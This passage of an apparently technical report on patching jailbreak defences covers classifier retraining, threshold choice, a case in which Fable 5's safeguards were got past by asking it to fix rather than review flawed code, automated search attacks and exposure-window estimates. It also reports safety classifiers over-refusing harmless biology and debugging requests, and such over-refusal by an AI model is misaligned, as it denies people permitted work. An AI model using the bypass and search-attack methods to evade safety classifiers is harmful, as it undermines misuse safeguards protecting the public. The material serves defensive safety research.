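| Hard samples only | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard samples and some easy ones | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| All 4,000 samples | 97.6% | 1.4% | 96.9% | 2.0% |

The original classifier blocked nearly all the role-play attacks, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless role-play. The patch fixed that while barely changing the share of attacks blocked. A patch therefore doesn't have to make a classifier stricter, at least when the old one was blocking a form of writing rather than a harmful purpose. The second row shows that the classifier needs some easy samples in its training, because it overcorrects when trained only on hard ones.

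Before release, the system calculates an F1 score for the new threat,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful and R is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier blocks. A score of 100% would mean that it made no mistakes. If F1 is below 90%, the system generates new data. It releases the classifier if F1 is at least 95% and the score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Anything in between gets an extra round of training.

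A patch took about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra round, and needed staff for only about two of those hours. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. The system met its target for 14 of 15 threats between April and June 2026. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the variants performed poorly in that language. Peng and colleagues had found only modest gains from better generating models, but the generator clearly matters when it can't write the kind of text the attack uses.

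### Updating without forgetting

Training a classifier on a new attack can make it less accurate on other prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a classifier's parameters, with LoRA. Both versions blocked nearly all the new attacks, but on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, the fully fine-tuned version had an F1 score of 80% and the LoRA version 85%.

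Their classifier has only 137 million parameters and learns from one prompt at a time. It reached its best result on a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. The number of updates ranged from 2 to 38, and encoded attacks and attacks in Zulu were among the slowest to learn. One or two examples may be enough for a jailbreak that always uses the same template, but too few for one that changes the text itself, such as by encoding or translating it.

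Sangfor uses more computation to avoid forgetting. For each patch, it trains a new classifier from the same base model, using the data from all earlier patches, which takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. If a patch goes wrong, the company can return to the previous version. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's threats. Its updates were sometimes faster, but its final scores were lower on all six. It didn't adapt at all to two threats whose prompts looked like ordinary text, because its detector didn't recognise them as new.

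### Training against an attacker that responds

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, address the problem of fixed attacks by training a classifier in rounds. In each round, an attack program tries to disguise prompts so that the current classifier misjudges them, and the classifier then learns from the results. The program disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the classifier can't judge a prompt by its disguise alone.

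The classifier learns by minimising the average of

CE(G(x̃), y) + λ CE(G(x), y).

Here x is the original prompt, x̃ is its disguised version, y is the correct label and G is the classifier. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The second term keeps the classifier from getting worse on undisguised prompts. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, so both versions count equally.

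The finished classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and allowed nearly all the harmless prompts in six other sets. It did best of the classifiers compared on two tests of excessive refusals. Training against an attacker that adapts should make a patch harder to bypass than training on a fixed set of variants. But the 95.0% comes from benchmark prompts, so it doesn't show how long the classifier would withstand a new search.

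### Newer patches that need no retraining

Peng and colleagues found that adding text to the prompt was much less effective than fine-tuning once they had many variants, but it can still work well against a single family. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tests a patch that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour just before the model answers. Without the patch, many-shot attacks succeeded up to 63.5% of the time on a small Llama model, and their success rate on a small Qwen model rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. With the patch, longer attacks did no better than shorter ones. The safe example worked best when placed at the end.

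The effect of this kind of patch is harder to predict when the prompt already contains other safety instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that the effect of examples in the prompt depended on the kind of defensive instruction. A provider should therefore test the exact combination it plans to use.

Another approach is to update a store of attack information that the safeguard can check. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that builds its own store and revises it using feedback. Across more than ten attack families and three target models, it detected 93.1% of attacks from the input alone and 93.9% when it also checked the output. Ming and colleagues argue that systems that store past attacks generalise poorly to variants. A provider could still use such a store until a retrained classifier is ready, since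 adding an entry takes much less time than training.

### Choosing the threshold

A classifier's score is only useful once the provider has decided where to block. Let R(t) be the share of harmless queries that the new classifier refuses at threshold t, and let R₀ be the share that the old one refused. To follow the method of Peng and colleagues, the provider chooses the lowest t for which

R(t) ≤ R₀.

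This blocks as many attacks as possible without raising the refusal rate, but the result depends on which harmless queries the provider uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Anthropic also tested a probe of the model's internal activity at the same WildChat refusal rate as its other classifiers, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than those classifiers did.

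Suppose a provider tests a patched classifier on prompts kept out of training: 500 attacks of the kind already seen, 500 altered ones, 100,000 ordinary queries and 2,000 harmless biology questions. These numbers are invented. The classifier blocks every prompt that scores at or above the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | Seen attacks blocked (of 500) | Altered attacks blocked (of 500) | Ordinary queries refused (of 100,000) | Biology questions refused (of 2,000) |
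|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 60 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 499 | 488 | 420 | 190 |
| 0.6 | 498 | 479 | 210 | 130 |
| 0.7 | 496 | 465 | 98 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 490 | 430 | 55 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 462 | 340 | 20 | 44 |

If the provider considers only ordinary queries, it should choose 0.7, where the new classifier refuses 98 of them and the old one refused 100. The new classifier would then block 961 of the 1,000 attacks instead of 110, but it would refuse 96 of the biologists' questions instead of 80. To avoid refusing more ordinary queries or more biologists' questions than before, the provider would have to choose 0.8, which would let through 80 attacks instead of 39.

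The provider could also keep 0.7 for most accounts and use 0.8 for verified biologists. Or it could add more harmless biology to the training data and rerun the test. That would take a few more hours, but it might reduce biology refusals without letting more attacks through. If the jailbreak is already public and very dangerous, the provider could use 0.7 in the meantime and accept the extra refusals for a day.

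Small differences in such a table can be due to chance. When a test produces about 100 refusals, random variation can easily move the count by 20 in either direction, so the true refusal rate for ordinary queries at 0.7 could be higher than the old classifier's. As with the alarm threshold for accounts, the provider should confirm its choice on queries it didn't use to make that choice.

The choice matters more if the attacker can keep trying. At 0.7, 7% of the altered attacks get through, and at 0.8, 14% do. Over 10 independent attempts, at least one would succeed 52% of the time at 0.7 and 78% of the time at 0.8.

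## How patches have held up after release

A patch can pass every test before release and still fail within weeks, because attackers change their prompts in response. It can also block legitimate requests that the provider didn't think to test. There is much less public evidence about real patches than about benchmarks. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off three days after its release.

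### What to measure

| Measure | How a provider can test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patch blocks the reported technique | Replay the original prompts many times | Any change to the prompts |
| Whether it blocks variants | Have people and programs alter the prompts | Variants that the testers don't try |
| How long until the next bypass | Record when each new bypass appears | Bypasses that nobody reports |
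| How many more legitimate requests it refuses | Run the old and new classifiers on the same harmless queries | Specialised uses that the queries don't include |

A high block rate on the reported prompts is the easiest result for a patch to achieve, because a rule that matches their text could block all of them without blocking any variants.

The time until the next bypass depends on how hard people are trying, so hours of effort are a fairer measure than days. A patch that lasts six months without anyone testing it may be weaker than one that lasts a week in a contest with a large prize. But hours of effort are still a noisy measure, because bypasses of strong safeguards are rare. Suppose testers find four bypasses in 2,000 hours before a patch and one in 2,000 hours after it. If the patch had done nothing, a split of five bypasses at least this favourable to it would still happen by chance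 almost one time in five.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch and had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier should still reach only low-risk material. When a classifier blocked a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

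Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, describes their report in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked her to review it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws, since the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

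On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

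Kahn reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken by phone with the White House about the findings. He also cited an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer might have inflamed tensions with the administration. If so, the strength of the government's response is a poor measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

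Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The public could therefore use the technique on the original Fable 5 for about three days. Withdrawing the model ended this exposure long before the patch was ready. The 18 days until the government lifted the controls also included reviews and talks, so they don't show how long the patch took. Few providers would withdraw their best model every time someone reported a jailbreak, so this case is a poor guide to how long exposure normally lasts.

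Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

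This is a good result for the reported technique, but Anthropic gave no figure for variants. The share of attempts that still gets through could also matter, since an attacker can retry. Anthropic's point about missing detail is therefore important, because an attacker who gets past the classifier may still not get useful help.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it published no before-and-after rates. Tech Jacks Solutions quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions included a switch to the weaker model. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 2% on one of its benchmarks. These figures include correct blocks as well as mistakes, so they aren't false-positive rates, but the same count after the patch would have shown roughly how much the patch affected ordinary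 users.

The harm from a false positive also depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's own products, a weaker model still answers a flagged request. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, tells customers that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and that their software should be ready to handle refusals. An app that isn't ready could stop in the middle of a task.

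Anthropic says the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, are meant to stop the same risky exchanges as before but now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. This exception probably covers much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so part of what the July patch blocked may no longer count as a jailbreak. A provider therefore has to record changes in its rules when it measures how long a patch lasts.

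### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

People disagreed about whether Fable 5 should have refused the Amazon researchers' requests. Its classifiers blocked a direct request to look for flaws, but a reworded request produced much the same information. On that basis, the reworded request was a jailbreak, though a minor one.

Moussouris argues that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests, so they didn't bypass the safeguards. People who protect software need a model to fix flaws, explain why the fixes matter and write tests for them. She predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

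Anthropic treated the technique as a borderline case that reached into the safety margin. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The technique therefore gave attackers almost nothing new, which would put it at the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale.

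There is still reason to take the technique seriously, because rewording that gets a low-risk request past a classifier might also work for a more dangerous one. But Anthropic found that the technique exposed none of the advanced hacking abilities that set the underlying model apart, and testers who spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch found no universal jailbreak.

Moussouris's prediction was partly right. The new classifier blocked the technique, but it also somewhat hindered people who write and debug code. The day after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris published a follow-up arguing that the United States was still slowing its defenders.

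The Amazon researchers' method also didn't involve searching with many queries, so account monitoring would probably have missed it, and Anthropic had to learn about it from a report.

### Other bypass claims against Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models claimed to have broken it with prompts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputes the claim. According to OffSeq's summary of that article, published under the same title, Anthropic said that the method hadn't got past its separate classifiers, that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general, public information.

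0DIN, a company that collects jailbreak reports, replayed jailbreaks it already knew about. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of them had worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, but only 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. 0DIN has the prompts, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed the results. The count also doesn't show how much any of the 11 would help an attacker.

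Neither of these claims shows that anyone has found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimated in July that finding one would cost more than $14,000. If the researcher who retried the Inception jailbreak on Claude in November is right, Anthropic's fix failed the easiest test of a patch, which is blocking the jailbreak it was made for.

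### How detectors age as jailbreaks change

A classifier can become less accurate even if nobody designs an attack against it, because the jailbreaks in circulation change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers found 76 suitable templates there, each usable with any harmful request. They simulated ten jailbreak attempts a day, half by novices, who tended to pick the templates with the most votes, and half by experienced users, who tended to pick those gaining votes fastest. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless queries came from WildChat.

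Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on human-labelled data from the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

To keep up, the researchers retrained the classifier every week on its own decisions. If fₜ₋₁ is last week's classifier and Dₜ₋₁ is all the training data so far, the new training set is

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ ∪ {(x, fₜ₋₁(x)) for every prompt x from week t}.

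The researchers trained the next classifier, fₜ, on Dₜ. Nobody labelled any data after the first month. This works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the old classifier still recognises most new versions, and the new one can learn from them what has changed.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries.

| Retraining | Missed over the whole test | Missed in the last month |
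|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Monthly, with the classifier's own labels | Not reported | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 0.3% | Not reported |

Weekly retraining with the classifier's own labels did as well as retraining with correct labels, which would have required people to check every prompt. Monthly retraining was also enough by the end of the test. The schedule mattered more when the researchers started with only one week of labelled data and allowed the classifier to wrongly flag 0.3% of harmless queries. It then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly, 4.4% when retrained monthly and 4.5% when retrained every two months, which was no better than never retraining it.

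Self-labelling can also make the classifier worse, because its mistakes become training data. With one week of initial labels and a false-positive rate of 1%, also counted in queries, the classifier missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 2.0% without it. Retraining only on the prompts that the classifier was least sure about saved computing time, but even with a full month of initial labels, the result was slightly worse than with no retraining.

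The low error rates come from a fairly easy test. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. The data contained only single-prompt jailbreaks written by people. These drew on few templates, so many of each week's jailbreaks used a template the classifier had already been trained on. A provider could expect similar results for prompts that people copy from one another, but not for a new jailbreak method.

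The researchers showed this with two automated attacks missing from the data, GCG and AutoDAN. The regularly retrained classifier caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. If a provider had used the classifier to label this traffic, most of the attacks would have entered the next training set as harmless.

### Finding jailbreaks that the classifier doesn't recognise

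To find new methods, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. It works in four steps:

1. **Filter.** It looks only at prompts that drew a harmful answer.
2. **Separate.** A language model splits the prompt into a reusable template and the specific request.
3. **Retry.** The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
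4. **Count.** If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the template a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 79% of the effective GCG prompts and 51% of the effective AutoDAN prompts. Across the main data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries. That is too many mistakes for automatic blocking, but people could check the flagged templates and add the real jailbreaks to the next training set. Active monitoring could also detect 75% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers but were missed by the classifier.

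The method would miss a jailbreak that works on every biology question but nothing else, because that jailbreak would produce only one kind of harm and fall below the threshold. A provider whose strongest safeguards cover narrow subjects would therefore need test requests from each protected subject.

### Blocking one prompt and stopping the search

People spread jailbreaks gradually, which gives defenders time to retrain a classifier, but a search program can make a new jailbreak whenever the old one stops working. UK AISI warns that Boundary Point Jailbreaking is not a one-off flaw. It bases this warning on an argument by Davies and colleagues that the attack exploits fundamental properties of classifier-based defences.

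The evidence supports much of this claim. The same method defeated classifiers from two companies and a simple one that the researchers built, without relying on a known mistake in any of them. The researchers also explain mathematically why the search makes progress, but they describe their explanation as a stylised model that can't guarantee success on a real system. They didn't test classifiers whose decisions are highly random. Blocking one finished prompt clearly won't end the search, but some change to the classifier might still make the search impractical.

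Davies and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it, and withheld the code, the finished prompts and important details of the method. Each company reproduced the attack with UK AISI and began working on mitigations. Anthropic's early results suggest that training a classifier on successful prompts may help it recognise unseen ones. Of the mitigations described, this comes closest to a patch for the whole method. But an attacker could run the search again on the retrained classifier, and withstanding a new search is harder than recognising prompts from earlier ones.

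A provider can measure the difference by running the search on private copies of its system before and after a patch. If the search needs Q₀ queries before the patch and Q₁ after it, the useful figure is

R = Q₁ / Q₀.

If R is close to 1, the patch has blocked a prompt but barely slowed the search. If R is 10, a search like the one against Constitutional Classifiers would need 6.6 million queries and about $3,300 in fees. The provider should average several searches because chance affects how long each one takes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

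Replaying old jailbreaks can't replace this test because it doesn't measure how many queries a program would need to find a new one. The fall from 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 to 11 on Fable 5 shows only that newer safeguards stop most of the prompts in 0DIN's collection.

Fast patching also has less effect when searches are quick. Suppose a search takes S days, each jailbreak works for D days before the provider blocks it, and the attacker starts a new search after each patch. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for a share

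D / (S + D)

of the time. The search against GPT-5's classifier took two days. If every patch took ten days, the attacker would have a working jailbreak 83% of the time, and if every patch took one day, 33% of the time. To bring the share down to 10%, the provider would have to find and block each jailbreak in about five hours.

The attacker could do better by searching for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. Any jailbreak that lasted at least two days would then give enough time to find a replacement, although a good patch might block the replacement too. Davies and colleagues paid $330 for the search against Constitutional Classifiers. At that price, weekly searches would cost about $17,000 a year in query fees if the provider never closed an account. Rapid response therefore works best on jailbreaks that took a person months to find, because the attacker can't quickly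 replace them.

### What accumulated patches do to refusals

Every patch can add a few false positives, and a provider that answers each new jailbreak with a new filter accumulates them. If n filters each wrongly block a share r of harmless queries, and their mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless queries, nobody would notice the first one, but 20 filters would block about 1%. The total would be lower if the filters blocked many of the same harmless queries.

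A provider that retrains a single classifier can avoid this growth by resetting the threshold after each patch. But even if the total number of refusals stays level, some groups of users can be refused more often and others less. For example, a patch against jailbreaks that involve code could cause the classifier to refuse more requests from programmers and fewer from novelists.

Anthropic's work on biology shows that a provider can reverse overblocking. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release for other uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should block. Anthropic added detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training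 data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Users asking everyday health and educational questions benefited most. Professional biologists benefited much less, because Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and sensitive research requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many more attacks might get through.

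Adding exceptions one by one might have fixed the most common complaints sooner, but rewriting the rules dealt with their cause. A provider could follow the same order in an emergency by blocking a whole topic for a few days and then replacing the block with a narrower classifier. It should set a date for removing the temporary block, because an old filter that causes few complaints can easily stay in place for years.

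### Regression tests

Rerunning a saved collection of jailbreaks after every change is a form of regression test, which checks whether anything has gotten worse. The collection should also include variants of the jailbreaks and harmless queries sorted by subject. The invented results below show why one overall refusal rate isn't enough.

| Version | Past jailbreaks blocked | Ordinary queries refused | Debugging requests refused |
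|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patches | 70% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| After four patches | 92% | 0.10% | 1.5% |
| After eight patches | 97% | 0.10% | 2.1% |

In this example, each patch raised the refusal rate for debugging requests by a tenth. If the provider compared each version only with the previous one, it might accept every patch, even though eight patches would more than double the rate. It should also compare each new version with a fixed one, such as the classifier from the start of the year.

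Small increases in the share of requests blocked are hard to detect. The provider would need about 160,000 debugging requests for each version to reliably detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% using separate samples. It would need far fewer if it ran the same requests through both versions and looked only at those where the decision changed. Reading those requests would also show what kind of work the patch has started to block.

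The provider can use the same tests to find patches it no longer needs. It can switch off one old filter at a time on a private copy and replay the jailbreaks that the filter was meant to stop. If a newer model or classifier already blocks them and their variants, the provider can remove the filter and stop blocking some legitimate requests.

As with any test of a patch, the provider has to hold part of the collection out of training. It should also keep adding new harmless queries, since people find new uses for a model that last year's test set won't include.

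## Judging whether detection and patching together are enough

Bans slow the search for a jailbreak, and patches shorten the time it works. To judge whether the two together are enough, a provider has to estimate how long an attacker will still have a working jailbreak and how much harm the attacker can do in that time.

### How often an attacker has a working jailbreak

As calculated earlier, an attacker who alternates between S days of searching and D days of using what they find has a working jailbreak D / (S + D) of the time. If the search takes 60 days and the patch arrives after 3, that share is 3/63, or about 5%. If the search takes 2 days and the patch arrives after 18, it is 18/20, or 90%.

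Bans increase S. An attacker who needed 33,000 accounts, as in the earlier example, and could set up 550 a day would need 60 days to set them all up, even if the queries alone would take two. But bans would hardly slow a PAIR search, which needs only five accounts.

Quick patching reduces D. The table shows the share of time for each combination.

| Search time | Patch after 18 days | Patch after 3 days | Patch after 1 day |
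|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| 60 days | 23% | 5% | 2% |

Bans alone would cut the share from the worst case of 90% to 23%, and a three-day patch alone would cut it to 60%. The provider would need to do both to cut it to 5%.

If the attacker searches for the next jailbreak while still using the current one, the share becomes D/S, capped at 100%. With a 60-day search and a three-day patch, the share barely changes.

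### How long a search takes now

Automated search has made small values of S more realistic. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons classifiers. It compared the system with the best human submissions to its April to September bounty programmes, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants had weeks to months.

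If every patch took three days, an attacker who needed six weeks per search would have a working jailbreak about 7% of the time, while an attacker who needed two days would have one 60% of the time. Outsiders probably can't match Anthropic's system yet, because that system presumably didn't have to replace banned accounts and Anthropic hasn't yet published a detailed description of it. But a provider that estimates S from human testers alone may be far too optimistic.

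### Jailbreaks that nobody notices

A few unnoticed jailbreaks can make the average exposure window much longer. Suppose the provider patches nine out of ten jailbreaks within 3 days, but the tenth belongs to a quiet user and lasts 180 days. The average exposure window is then

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 180 = 20.7 days.

If each jailbreak takes 60 days to find, the attacker has a working one about 26% of the time. A provider that averaged only the jailbreaks it had caught would calculate that they last 3 days and that the attacker has a working one 5% of the time. Patching those nine jailbreaks in one day instead of three would lower the 26% by less than two percentage points, so the provider would gain much more by noticing the tenth sooner.

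In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it had given less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. It has since developed a method that takes less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding, stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

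On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed. Harmful requests that Claude didn't refuse are also a natural place to look for new jailbreaks.

However, the 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. A prompt that deceives Claude about a request's purpose might also deceive it about the conversation. And if the false-positive rate is per conversation, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would get about 10,000 false flags. That is too many for people to read, though the priority scores would help sort them.

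### Attackers who share jailbreaks

The calculation so far covers one attacker. If several people search independently and share what they find, each gets a jailbreak as soon as the luckiest succeeds. Suppose that m people search, each takes S days on average, and a search is equally likely to succeed on any day. The average wait then falls to S/m, and the share of time with a working jailbreak rises to

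D / (S/m + D).

With S = 60 and D = 3, ten people who cooperate would have a jailbreak 33% of the time, compared with 5% for one person alone. Thirty people would have one 60% of the time, as if each search took two days.

Attackers who share a jailbreak risk exposing it, because a jailbreak that many people use is easier to notice. A group that sells access to a jailbreak without revealing the prompt may avoid some of this risk. Either way, a provider can't assume that each attacker has to start from scratch.

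### When one answer is enough

The share of time that a jailbreak works is a poor measure of risk if an attacker needs only a few minutes. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response inadequate on its own if a single harmful output can directly cause substantial harm, and more promising if each failure does little damage and an attacker needs help over a long period. It also helps if people usually try a jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, before using it for something dangerous, because the provider then has a chance to patch it first.

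They add that early discovery is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use techniques similar to those of malicious users. Automated search makes this condition less likely to hold, because a program can produce unusual prompts that no well-meaning person would come across.

An exposed share of 5% is about 17 days a year, in roughly six stretches of three days. Someone who needed advice at each stage of a long project would often have to wait weeks for the next answer, but if they could ask everything at once, they would need only the first stretch, and patching would not stop them.

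Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons rely on the first of these assumptions. In its February risk report, Anthropic expected that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks that keep the answers detailed and correct. But it acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and said it couldn't take a confident view on this. Its classifiers would still offer some protection, and its limited tests suggested that many jailbreaks make the answers much worse. Neither of these protections depends on fast patching, so if one session is enough, the provider has to rely mainly on the classifier and on detecting the search for jailbreaks.

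### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The developer uses classifiers, identity checks and bans, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

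The argument turns the results of safeguard tests into an estimate of risk in four steps:

1. **Measure the effort.** Skilled testers try to get answers to harmful requests that experts have chosen. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered over time, and scores each answer by how helpful it is compared with one from an unguarded model.
2. **Add the effect of bans.** The developer doesn't close the testers' accounts, because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their results. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.
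3. **Convert effort into risk.** The developer estimates how many attackers would give up because of the extra time.
4. **Check the response time.** A simulation shows how quickly risk would rise if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

The third step needs some mathematics. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed, and the chance of success is p₀(r/Q). If getting past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days in total, the attacker reaches the same chance later:

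p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q),

where p₁ is the chance of success with the safeguards. The expected harm per year is

R = nH ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where n is the number of attempts a year, H is the harm from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after t days and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and subtracts the value of R without any assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

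Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 attempts a year. With an unguarded model, an attempt takes 60 days, and 10% of those carried through to the end succeed. Half of the attackers would continue for 60 days, but only a tenth would continue for 150. The unguarded model would then lead to 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successes a year. If bans and classifiers added 90 days, there would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If attackers without any assistant would succeed 0.05 times a year, the safeguards would reduce the assistant's contribution from 0.45 to 0.05 successes a year.

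In the fourth step, the simulation starts attempts at random times and then releases a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still need time to carry out their projects. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily and expect a real developer to respond as fast as it can.

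Comparing an exposure window with the time attackers need is more informative than looking only at the share of time exposed. A month may be acceptable if attackers need much longer, but an hour may be too long if they need only one answer.

### Testing the assumptions

The safety case depends most on the assumption that causing harm takes time, at least two weeks in the calculation. Clymer and colleagues admit their argument is hard to make for threats that need only a few requests, because the developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough. They leave that problem open.

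Automated search also creates a problem for how Clymer and colleagues measure effort. They count the time an attacker spends getting past safeguards, assuming that more time discourages more people. But a two-day automated search may take only an hour of a person's attention, so the developer should count money and accounts as well as hours. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000. At one dollar each, 33,000 accounts would cost slightly more than that, but at ten cents each they would cost only $3,300.

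The testers must also be at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them for success and avoid anyone who owns shares in the company. Anthropic's automated system now matches or beats the best human submissions, so a test that seemed cautious in 2025 could overestimate how long the safeguards would hold if the testers lack such tools.

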